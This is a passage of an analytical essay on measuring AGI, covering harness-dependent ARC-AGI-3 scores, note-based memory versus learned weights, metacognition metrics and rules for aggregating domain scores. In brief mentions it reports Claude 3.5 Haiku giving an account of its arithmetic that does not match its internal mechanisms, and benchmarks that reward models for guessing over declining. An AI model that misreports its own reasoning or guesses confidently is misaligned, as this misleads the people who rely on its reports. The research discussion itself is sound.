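The games of ARC-AGI-3 show how much this choice can matter. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both in the standard harness, which has the same minimal interface for every company's models and carries forward only the model's own notes, and in one called Provider Adapter, which uses features that the model's developer designed. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The headline scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort:

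| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

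At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting, 45 at high and 80 at low. With its reasoning preserved, the model did almost equally well at every setting. Each of these runs also cost less than its counterpart, which further weakens the argument from cost.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely cause in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old text raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI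 had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured an even larger gap in its own runs.

ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now reports scores both with and without such settings, and the ARC Prize testing policy says the two harnesses answer "different evaluation questions". ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

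The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to a harness, but the lower score came from one too. Neither harness reproduces the conditions of the human testers, who had no scratch pad but did keep their thoughts from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter is arguably the closer match in that respect, and everything it preserves came from the model. It would be odd to call this a contortion, since the human testers also kept their train of thought.

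The choice can reverse a ranking. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 79% to 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2, without stating the harness. The same column gives GPT-5.6 its standard score of 7.78%, so the listed scores come from different kinds of test.

A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, so a grade should name both and come from one fixed combination. AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several AI systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them. The same applies to one model in several harnesses. If it learns games well in one and remembers customers well in another, those results don't show a single system that does both.

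These results don't measure retention directly, since each game is a single run. But a model in the standard harness works roughly like an agent that starts a new session after every move with only its notes. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra lost more than a third of its score that way. An office agent that starts a new session once a day would presumably lose less, but the result suggests that even a very capable model doesn't write down everything it needs.

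A reasonable rule for retention would be to count notes that a system wrote from its own experience and that come with the product, and to report the system's score with and without them. Products with external memory could then pass simple recall tests, but it is harder to determine whether they retain skills.

### Taking the notes away

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that memory outside the model doesn't count. They compare it to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps only when something about the situation prompts the writer to open it, whereas a lesson the writer has absorbed is available everywhere. They accept that notes can improve a system a great deal and are often the better choice for information that changes or that somebody may need to inspect or delete. But they argue that without the notes, the model is no more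 competent than it was at the start.

Taking the notes away shows where a lesson is stored, but it may not show whether the system learned the lesson. Removing a LoRA module would also take away what the module had learned, yet Xu and colleagues count such a module as part of the model's lasting state. But their prediction that stored examples will be an inefficient way to learn rules for combining things doesn't depend on how one defines learning.

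Suppose a tariff class depends on which two materials an item is made of. With k materials there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The model gets a pair right if the store contains it, and otherwise answers correctly with probability at most α, using whatever similar examples it retrieves. To reach a target accuracy of A, the number of stored pairs n must satisfy:

$$n \geq \frac{A - \alpha}{1 - \alpha} \cdot \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

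With 100 materials there are 4,950 pairs. If α is 60% and the firm wants 90%, the store needs to hold three quarters of the pairs, or 3,713. For a suitable learning method that changes the weights, the number of examples needed depends on how complicated the rule is, not on the number of pairs. A simple rule could require far fewer than 3,713.

The result holds only while α is below the target. If the model can work out the rule from a few examples and apply it to new pairs 90% of the time, the minimum falls to zero. A note that states the rule could have the same effect. Better models should have a higher α, so the theorem is least likely to apply to the systems that matter most in this dispute. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this condition, and that nobody has yet confirmed their proposal on frontier models with equal computing budgets. In one experiment they cite, storing an agent's reflections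 in its weights worked better than storing them outside, especially on new types of question. In others, retrieval worked better or there was little difference.

In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) compared training a model on lessons from past attempts with supplying those lessons as input. The model had to move the hand of a simulated robot arm to within five centimetres of a cube. It wrote a short recap after each attempt, and at the start of a new one it received the recaps of similar attempts, with pictures. Tu then trained LoRA modules on the resulting attempts. Including the remembered lessons in the training raised success by only 1 percentage point over training on the actions alone, which could easily be chance. Giving the recaps back to a trained model, without further changing its weights, raised success by 34 points. The original model, with the recaps and no extra training,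 succeeded 48% of the time.

Tu's explanation is that training taught the model an average correction, such as always aiming a little to one side, while the recaps supplied the correction for the situation at hand. That is nearly the reverse of the diary argument, in which notes record particular cases and weights store the general lesson. But the experiment used one training recipe, and the test of the 1-point difference was too small to rule out a useful effect. On a harder task the recaps added only 6 points, and the margin of error included zero. Tu also cites a study of computer-using agents in which facts and procedures worked better in the context window and lessons in the weights.

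A system could also keep lessons both in external memory and in its weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) focuses on when stored experience should enter a model's training and when the system can remove the original records. This suggests that an evaluator could train the model, delete the records and repeat the exam to check whether a lesson has moved into the weights.

### Speed after practice

A clerk who has classified a thousand shipments no longer looks up the packaging rule. To test whether a system becomes fluent in the same way, one could give it the same kind of task a hundred times over several weeks, hold accuracy constant, and record how long each task takes and how much the system reads and writes. Notes should help early on, because the system doesn't have to rediscover the rule. But it still has to find, read and apply the note every time, so improvement should stop sooner than it would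 for a skill stored in its weights.

A fast system might still be using external memory. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, the model built a maze solver for one game and later added programs for combat and moving patrols. A saved program can run faster than any skilled person works. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which seems right. Speed can distinguish a practised routine from notes the system has to reread, but it can't show whether the routine is stored inside or outside the model.

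### Transfer to a changed task

A system that has learned the packaging rule from a teapot should apply it to a clock in a crate. A harder test would use another country's tariff, which expresses the same idea in different words. A good design needs several comparisons, because a system might do well on the new task without any memory. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tests an agent on the tasks of two users, which overlap very little, under four conditions: with no memory, with memory built up from scratch, with the other user's finished memory frozen, and with that memory as a starting point for further learning. The frozen condition shows the effect of the old lessons by themselves, and the last condition shows whether they help or hinder new learning.

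Notes can help with tasks other than the ones they were written from. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), memory built from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. It helped only where the new tasks still produced the kind of failure the notes addressed. This fits the coloured-grid comparison by Lenton and colleagues, in which good notes did at least as well as changed weights on familiar types of puzzle but much worse on new ones. It also fits Tu's result, since the robot's task stayed the same. So far, notes seem to substitute well for retained skill when the same problems come back, and less well as the problems change.

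Notes can also transfer between models. Tu's recaps helped the untrained model about as much as the trained ones, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites two studies in which skill documents written with one model were still useful to others. This helps a firm that wants to change supplier, but notes that any competent reader can use look more like a manual than like one system's skill.

### Old lessons against new ones

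Once the packaging rule changes, a system with both the old and new notes has to follow the new one, and the tester should check that it also stops using the old one in related calculations. But the newest note isn't always the right one. A port strike might suspend the rule for a week, or someone might send a forged instruction. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) builds paired test cases from conflicts like these, including outdated facts, temporary exceptions and deliberately misleading updates. It varies how many memories there are and how they are related, so a tester can tell whether the conflict or just the amount of material caused an error.

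This test is fair to both kinds of storage, since changing the weights can also leave an old habit in place or erase one that was still needed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that external stores "relocate" the trade-off between stability and plasticity rather than remove it. Old and new lessons compete when the system searches its notes and chooses what to put in the context window.

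### A growing store

The last test is to repeat the others with ten notes, a thousand and a hundred thousand, on the same computing budget for each task. Without a fixed budget, a system could make up for a disorganised store by reading more of it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends judging larger memories by how much they improve the work, not by how much they hold. If performance keeps rising over months of varied work, the objection that notes can't scale becomes much weaker. If it peaks after a few weeks, Hendrycks and colleagues were right about the practical problem, even if one rejects their definition.

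*Learning on the Job* describes two ways any growing store can fail. Similar entries interfere with each other, and a change to one fact doesn't reach the notes that depend on it. A system with one note about packaging has neither problem, but after a year it might have forty notes that mention weight, eleven of them out of date. The same paper finds that earlier work on learning through skill documents reports success on single attempts and doesn't measure reliability over repeated ones. A system that finds the right note on Monday and misses it on Tuesday has stored the lesson but can't be relied on to use it, which the shipping firm would quickly notice.

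## Metacognition: knowing what one knows and acting on it

A system that finds the right note on some days and misses it on others would be easier to use if it flagged the days when it was likely to be wrong. The shipping firm could then check its work only on those days. This requires monitoring, to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and control, to act sensibly on that estimate. Researchers have standard measures of monitoring, but control is harder to score because the best action depends on how serious a mistake would be.

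### Three systems with the same accuracy

Suppose systems A, B and C each classify 100 shipments and get 60 right. A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. B assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 are right. C sorts its answers into the same two groups but assigns 99% to the first and 95% to the second.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A and B are perfectly calibrated, but C is not, because only 15% of its answers at 95% confidence are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. It is zero for A and B. For C it is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.80, or about 0.37.

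A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. B's 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of them, and 528 are ties, so B's AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875. C also scores 0.875, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values.

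The Brier score reflects both properties. If p is the confidence in an answer and o is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is the average squared difference over N answers, and lower is better:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(p_k - o_k)^2$$

One can split it into three parts. Let w be the share of answers in a group with the same confidence, a the group's accuracy, and ā the overall accuracy:

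$$BS = \sum_g w_g (p_g - a_g)^2 - \sum_g w_g (a_g - \bar{a})^2 + \bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

The first part is a penalty for poor calibration, and the second is a reward for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The third depends only on accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three systems. A has no penalty or reward, so its score is 0.24. B has a reward of 0.135, which lowers its score to 0.105. C has the same reward but also a penalty of 0.26.

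Suppose a clerk's check costs the firm $5 and always finds the right class, and a misclassified shipment costs $20. An unchecked answer with confidence p has an expected cost of 20(1 − p) dollars, so a check is worth paying for when p is below 75%. Under this rule, the clerk checks every answer from A, 40 from B and none from C.

| System | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Cost to the firm |
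|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | $500 |
| B | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 | $320 |
| C | 0.37 | 0.875 | 0.37 | $800 |

C costs the most but is easy to fix. Once the firm notices that C is right only 15% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, it can have the clerk check everything below 97%, which cuts the cost to $320. No cutoff helps with A, yet a framework that scored only calibration would give A full marks even though it can't pick out any of its errors.

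AUROC has a weakness too, because it depends on the mix of questions. If half are trivial and half are nearly impossible, almost any system will look self-aware. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that an easy task can accidentally inflate measured metacognition.

### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence rating from a language model is to ask for one. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. Both models were overconfident, and their ratings clustered around values like 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

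They then trained the models to give more accurate confidence estimates. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured what share agreed with the most common one. The target confidence was how often answers with that much agreement were right. For example, if nine samples in ten agreed, and such answers were right 70% of the time, the target was about 0.7.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three sets together. It had no training on the other three.

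| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
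| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On school mathematics, the untrained model's confidence was off by 75 points on average and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Training fixed most of the first problem and much of the second. Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from getting more questions right. On the unfamiliar sets the gains were smaller, and calibration on common misconceptions got worse. That may be because the method treats agreement among a model's answers as a sign of truth, and a model that has learned a popular myth will probably repeat it in all ten samples.

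When Steyvers and colleagues left out the step that looked up actual accuracy, AUROC stayed about the same but calibration error was 0.27 higher on average. So the difference between B and C also occurs in real models, and calibration error can be reduced in much the same way.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the models could use this skill in another form. Given two questions, the model had to pick the one it was more likely to answer correctly, as a system must when it can send only one declaration to the clerk. Training models to rate single answers improved their ratings but not their picking, and training them to pick didn't improve their ratings. Training on both tasks improved both in GPT-4.1-mini, but in Llama it made picking worse than training on picking alone. They conclude that the models learned two separate routines rather than one general sense of their own reliability.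 The brain research they cite finds that human metacognition is also partly specific to the task, though partly general.

Both models were well behind the frontier by late 2026, so the "before" columns are a poor guide to current systems. The failure of transfer is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that a model's good score on one confidence test is weak evidence of how it will do on others.

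*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* points out that a model can become more reliable in practice by giving lower confidence to questions that look difficult. This takes no self-knowledge, since anyone could rate the questions that way without seeing the model. The shipping firm might not care, as long as the ratings work. But language models have some unusual strengths and weaknesses, and general signs of difficulty fail where these differ from people's.

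### Reports about internal states

Researchers can rule out this kind of guesswork by comparing a model's report with what happens inside it. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, it answered correctly using several internal mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it had done the sum, it described steps that didn't match these mechanisms. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* as a reason to test such reports systematically.

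Ji-An and colleagues borrowed a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers chose a "direction", which is a way to reduce such a list to one number, and used that number to label sentences about moral and immoral behaviour 0 or 1. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one, with only the examples to indicate which direction the labels tracked.

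Ji-An and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. An 8-billion-weight Llama labelled more accurately as the number of examples grew. Its accuracy was highest for the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and lower for directions with no obvious meaning, especially those that accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Its accuracy also stayed well below that of an ideal observer of the activations. Ji-An and colleagues infer that a model can report on only a small part of what goes on inside it. In another task, the model had to write a sentence whose activations would match a given label, and again it did best on the moral direction.

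But the model could have passed the labelling task without introspecting. If the sentences labelled 1 are mostly about stealing and lying, it can label the next one by its topic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, makes this objection but accepts the control results as evidence of intentional control. The version of the control task in which the model writes its own sentence seems open to a similar doubt, since a sentence about stealing will tend to produce the matching activations whether or not the model has access to them.

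*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's reports depend on its internal state or only on the text. The experimenters inserted activations that encoded a competing belief into the model and left the text unchanged. A model that relied only on the text would give the same report as before. The reports shifted with the internal state, which is much better evidence that they depend on it.

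Lindsey's own experiments also tampered with the activations. According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), Lindsey computed the activation pattern for a concept and injected it while the model was working. The model's reports about itself responded to the injection, and it detected the change before the concept had affected any of its text, so it can't have done so by rereading its own words.

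These are fairly convincing demonstrations that some reports depend on internal states, but they bear less directly on the AGI criterion. Detecting that a concept is unusually active is a different ability from judging whether a teapot is in the right tariff class, which is the ability the firm would use. A system could easily have either one without the other.

### Handing questions to a teammate

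Animals can't report how confident they are, so psychologists test their metacognition by letting them skip difficult trials and checking whether they skip the ones they would have failed. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this approach to language models, partly because a model trained on so much human writing can describe its inner life convincingly whether or not the description is true.

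In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model first takes a test to show the experimenter which questions it can answer. It then sees a record of a teammate's right and wrong answers to similar questions. In the game itself, the model must either answer each question or pass it to the teammate, and the goal is for the pair to get as many right as possible. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it got right in the first test and pass the others to the teammate.

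A model might also pass on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured how closely the decision to answer tracked the model's earlier success after controlling for features such as the question's topic, length and human-rated difficulty. Where possible, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The resulting partial correlation is 0 if the decisions reflect nothing beyond those features and 1 if they match earlier success perfectly.

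The highest value across 17 models released up to August 2025 and four sets of questions was 0.3. Many values were clearly above zero, and newer models tended to do better, but few models succeeded on all four sets.

Part of the problem was that the models' confidence signal was weak. The closest available measure of a model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, and the AUROC of these probabilities was only between 0.5 and 0.75. Ackerman therefore also tested how well the models used the signal they had, by comparing their decisions with how evenly they had spread probability over the possible answers. The best model scored nearly 0.5 on this measure, so even this weak signal influenced the models' behaviour less than it could have.

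Some models hardly delegated at all, even when a teammate had a perfect record. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering questions themselves, which suggests a habit from training. Others followed misleading cues. Several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were relatively good at those. The models' knowledge wasn't very stable either, since nearly 30% of their answers to the questions they kept differed from the ones they had given in the first test.

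The most practical measure is whether the team beat its better member. Only the team with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, by 5.4 percentage points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its better member alone. If the shipping firm had run one of these systems alongside its clerk, it would usually have done better to give all the work to whichever was more accurate.

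Nobody has published comparable results for people, and Ackerman lists a human comparison as future work. Without that comparison, we can tell from the 0.3 figure that the ability is weak, but not how far below human level it is.

### Guessing instead of declining

A system without a teammate can still decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions that models must answer from their weights alone. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

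A second model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer anyway:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A hallucination rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort with 79% of answers right and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong and 9% were partly right or unanswered, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. At the test's launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, but it got about 22% of the questions wrong and only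 16% right.

The rates varied widely among leading models in late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its figures from late October were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate alone can't show that Gemini 4 Argon knows its own limits far better than GPT-6.2 Astra does. Suppose systems A and B from the earlier example take such a test. A could answer everything, or it could decline 90 questions picked at random. B could answer only when its confidence is 90%.

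| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| A declines 90 at random | 6 | 4 | 90 | 4% | 2 |
| B answers only at 90% | 54 | 6 | 40 | 13% | 48 |

A gets the best rate in the table by declining blindly, while B, which has real information about its own errors, gets a rate three times as bad. The net score ranks them sensibly, but it can also reward blind declining. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, which would have put it fourth of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to this, as the lowest share of questions attempted was 42%.

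Several results suggest that willingness to guess explains much of the spread. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Such a small model is unlikely to have the best self-knowledge, though a model that knows almost none of the answers is right to decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The current leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort, compared with the 11% reported at high effort. If the two runs used the same questions, thinking for longer made the model more willing to answer questions it then got wrong.

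Training could easily produce such habits. Most benchmarks count only right answers, so a guess can never lose points. B should therefore answer all 100 questions and score 60 instead of 54, and a developer who trains on such scores will end up with a model that guesses. The instruction to answer "if confident" is vague because it sets no threshold. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, as in the net score, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the threshold is 90%. Two models with identical self-knowledge could apply different thresholds and get very different rates.

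Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and they list willingness to take risks among the propensities. The hallucination rate reflects both. A low rate together with many right answers is decent evidence of self-knowledge, since a system that declines at random gives up right answers as fast as wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2's three highest settings have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Argon scored at most 64. Its hallucination rate was 4%, so it got at most about 65% of the questions right, compared with Fable's 79%. These numbers don't show whether it knew less or held back answers it could have given.

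A better test would ask the model the declined questions again and require an answer. If the model had declined at random, it would be as accurate on these questions as on the others. B would get only 15% of them right. The tester could also vary the stated penalty for mistakes. A system with good control should decline more questions as the penalty rises, starting with those it is least likely to answer correctly.

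### Asking, correcting and studying

Declining to answer is a rather crude form of control, because a system could often find the answer instead. Jackson and colleagues observe that models with poor knowledge of their own limits search when they don't need to and fail to search when they do. They suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has little knowledge but seldom guesses, may suit work where it can send questions to outside tools.

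Morris and colleagues count asking a person for clarification among the prerequisites for generality, but a system must also judge when to ask. Suppose a manager tells the customs system to "use the lower rate for the lamps", and there are two shipments of lamps. Only the manager can say which was meant, so more knowledge of the tariff won't help. If both readings are equally likely, a mistake costs $20 and an interruption costs $5, then guessing costs $10 on average and the system should ask. If one reading is 80% likely, choosing it costs $4 on average and the system should go ahead. A single confidence figure isn't enough for this decision, because it doesn't show whether the doubt is about the tariff or about what the manager wants.

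The tests described so far barely measure this ability. The AA-Omniscience questions are meant to be unambiguous, and the grader puts a reply that asks for more context in the same category as one that admits ignorance. The Delegate Game comes closer to measuring it, but the teammate just takes over the question without explaining anything.

To correct an error, a system has to notice it, identify what was wrong and change that without spoiling what was right. Ackerman's Second Chance Game removes the need to notice the error. The model sees a question from the earlier test again, with a prompt stating that its previous answer was wrong, which may or may not be true. The prompt doesn't include that answer, so to avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said.

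Since models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, Ackerman compared telling them that their earlier answer was wrong with telling them only that it had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible increase. Some may have changed more often because they were picking answers more erratically. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results on both sets of questions fitted none of the simpler explanations. They weren't the models that did best at delegating, so predicting one's own answer and judging whether it is right appear to be separate skills.

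In practice, mistakes are harder to correct because nobody points them out. Even pointing them out may not be enough, since systems in Continual Learning Bench often kept a wrong hypothesis despite feedback. A system can also give way too easily. If it changes its answer whenever someone looks doubtful, it will abandon some right answers, so testers should count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

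Control also affects how fast a system learns. Suppose the customs system is 90% accurate on three kinds of goods and 30% accurate on a fourth, and each round of practice on one kind halves its error rate there. A round on the weakest kind raises accuracy there by 35 percentage points, while a round on any other kind raises it by 5. Choosing at random gains 12.5 points on average, so a system that identifies its weakest kind and practises it gains almost three times as much in the first round. Monitoring only helps if the system uses it to choose what to practise, instead of practising whatever comes first on the list.

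Deciding what to store works similarly. A note is worth writing if the system will need the information again and won't otherwise have it. The coloured-grid experiments by Lenton and colleagues showed how important it is to choose well.

Psychologists call a learner's estimate of how well they have learned something a judgment of learning. One could test an AI system's judgments of learning by having it study fifty items and predict which it will recall in a new session, then calculating the AUROC of its predictions against its actual recall. A model with fixed weights should predict that it will recall only what it has written down. If such a model tells the clerk that it will remember the packaging rule next month but makes no note of it, that prediction is a metacognitive error, even if the model has not yet misapplied the rule.

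## How a missing ability changes the grade

A tester has to combine a system's scores for learning, memory and metacognition with all its other scores. If the rule for combining them lets a system pass without an ability, that ability is optional in practice, even if the framework lists it as essential. GPT-5 is a useful test case because its published scores include a zero for retention.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

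Hendrycks and colleagues gave each model up to 10 points in each of their ten domains:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
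| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but none of the 30 extra points came from the items closest to metacognition and retained learning. Both models scored zero on memory storage, on the hallucination item and on adaptation, the card-sorting test of learning from feedback. These items are worth 15 points together, so a system could reach 85% while scoring zero on all of them.

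The grading also involves some judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and they accept that graders may reach different totals. Their first version gave GPT-5 58%. A one-point difference barely affects an average, but some other rules for combining scores are very sensitive to whether a score is zero or slightly above it.

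### Four ways to combine them

The loosest rule requires a system to do most tasks well. In the grid by Morris and colleagues, a Competent system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks and can do worse on the rest. GPT-5's scores aren't percentiles, but they can show how such a rule works. If half marks count as a pass, GPT-5 passes five of the ten domains, one short of a majority. One more point for vision would give it a majority despite its zero for storage, because a failed domain counts the same however low its score.

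The result also depends on which tasks are on the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim chooses the set. A company could, for example, list forty kinds of office document and only one memory test. Letting testers add tasks, as Morris and colleagues would, partly guards against this. The same paper acknowledges a reasonable reply to its objection, which is that if a system does expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding a further criterion can seem more metaphysical than practical.

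An average reflects how badly a system fails, but a zero in one of ten equally weighted domains still lowers the total by at most 10 points. Giving the domain more weight doesn't make it compulsory. If storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall to 44%, but a system with a zero in storage and full marks elsewhere would still get 70%.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a 90% score with "amnesia" because of this problem, and they recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is an odd comparison for a score that adds the parts together.

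A stricter rule would require a system to score above the human median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system in one of their three example profiles. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reads this profile as their bar for AGI, though their framework sets no bar. Under this rule, a system that scores below the median on one faculty fails, however well it scores on the others.

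Most people would fail a test that required them to score above the median on all ten faculties. Half of people are below the median on any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass. The real share must be higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, with scores following the usual bell curve, only one person in eleven would pass. A system that passed would therefore be more evenly capable than a typical person.

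Measurement error makes the rule even harder to meet. Suppose a system is slightly above the median in every area and has a 90% chance of scoring above the median on each test. If the errors are independent, the system passes all ten tests only about 35% of the time.

The strictest rule grades a system by its weakest score. This makes every ability required, but the rule is nearly useless for tracking progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero, although GPT-5 is much more capable. The ten-faculty rule is a version of this one, since it checks whether a system's lowest percentile is above 50.

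All these rules give a perfect system the same grade. Hendrycks and colleagues count only 100% as AGI, so GPT-5's zero for storage disqualified it regardless of its total, as it would under the weakest-score rule. The choice of rule matters for partial scores, which are the ones people quote, and for any framework that allows some failures.

The best rule depends on how tasks combine the abilities. If some jobs at the shipping firm need only reading and others need only memory, an average gives a reasonable estimate of how much of the work a system can do. If every declaration needs reading, arithmetic and a correction from last month, a system that scores zero for memory can't do any of them properly. GPT-5's scores are some evidence against the most extreme view, that one missing ability spoils all work, since the model has no storage but got full marks for mathematics. But a maths problem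 usually includes all the information needed to solve it, so this result is weaker evidence about customs work that relies on earlier corrections.

### Fourati's generalised means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for something between the average and the weakest score. His complaint about the average is its compensability, the degree to which strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. He replaced it with a family of means that a single number, p, makes more or less forgiving:

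$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, as fractions between 0 and 1, with any zero replaced by a tiny positive number. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, taken as a limit, it gives the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores dominate, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

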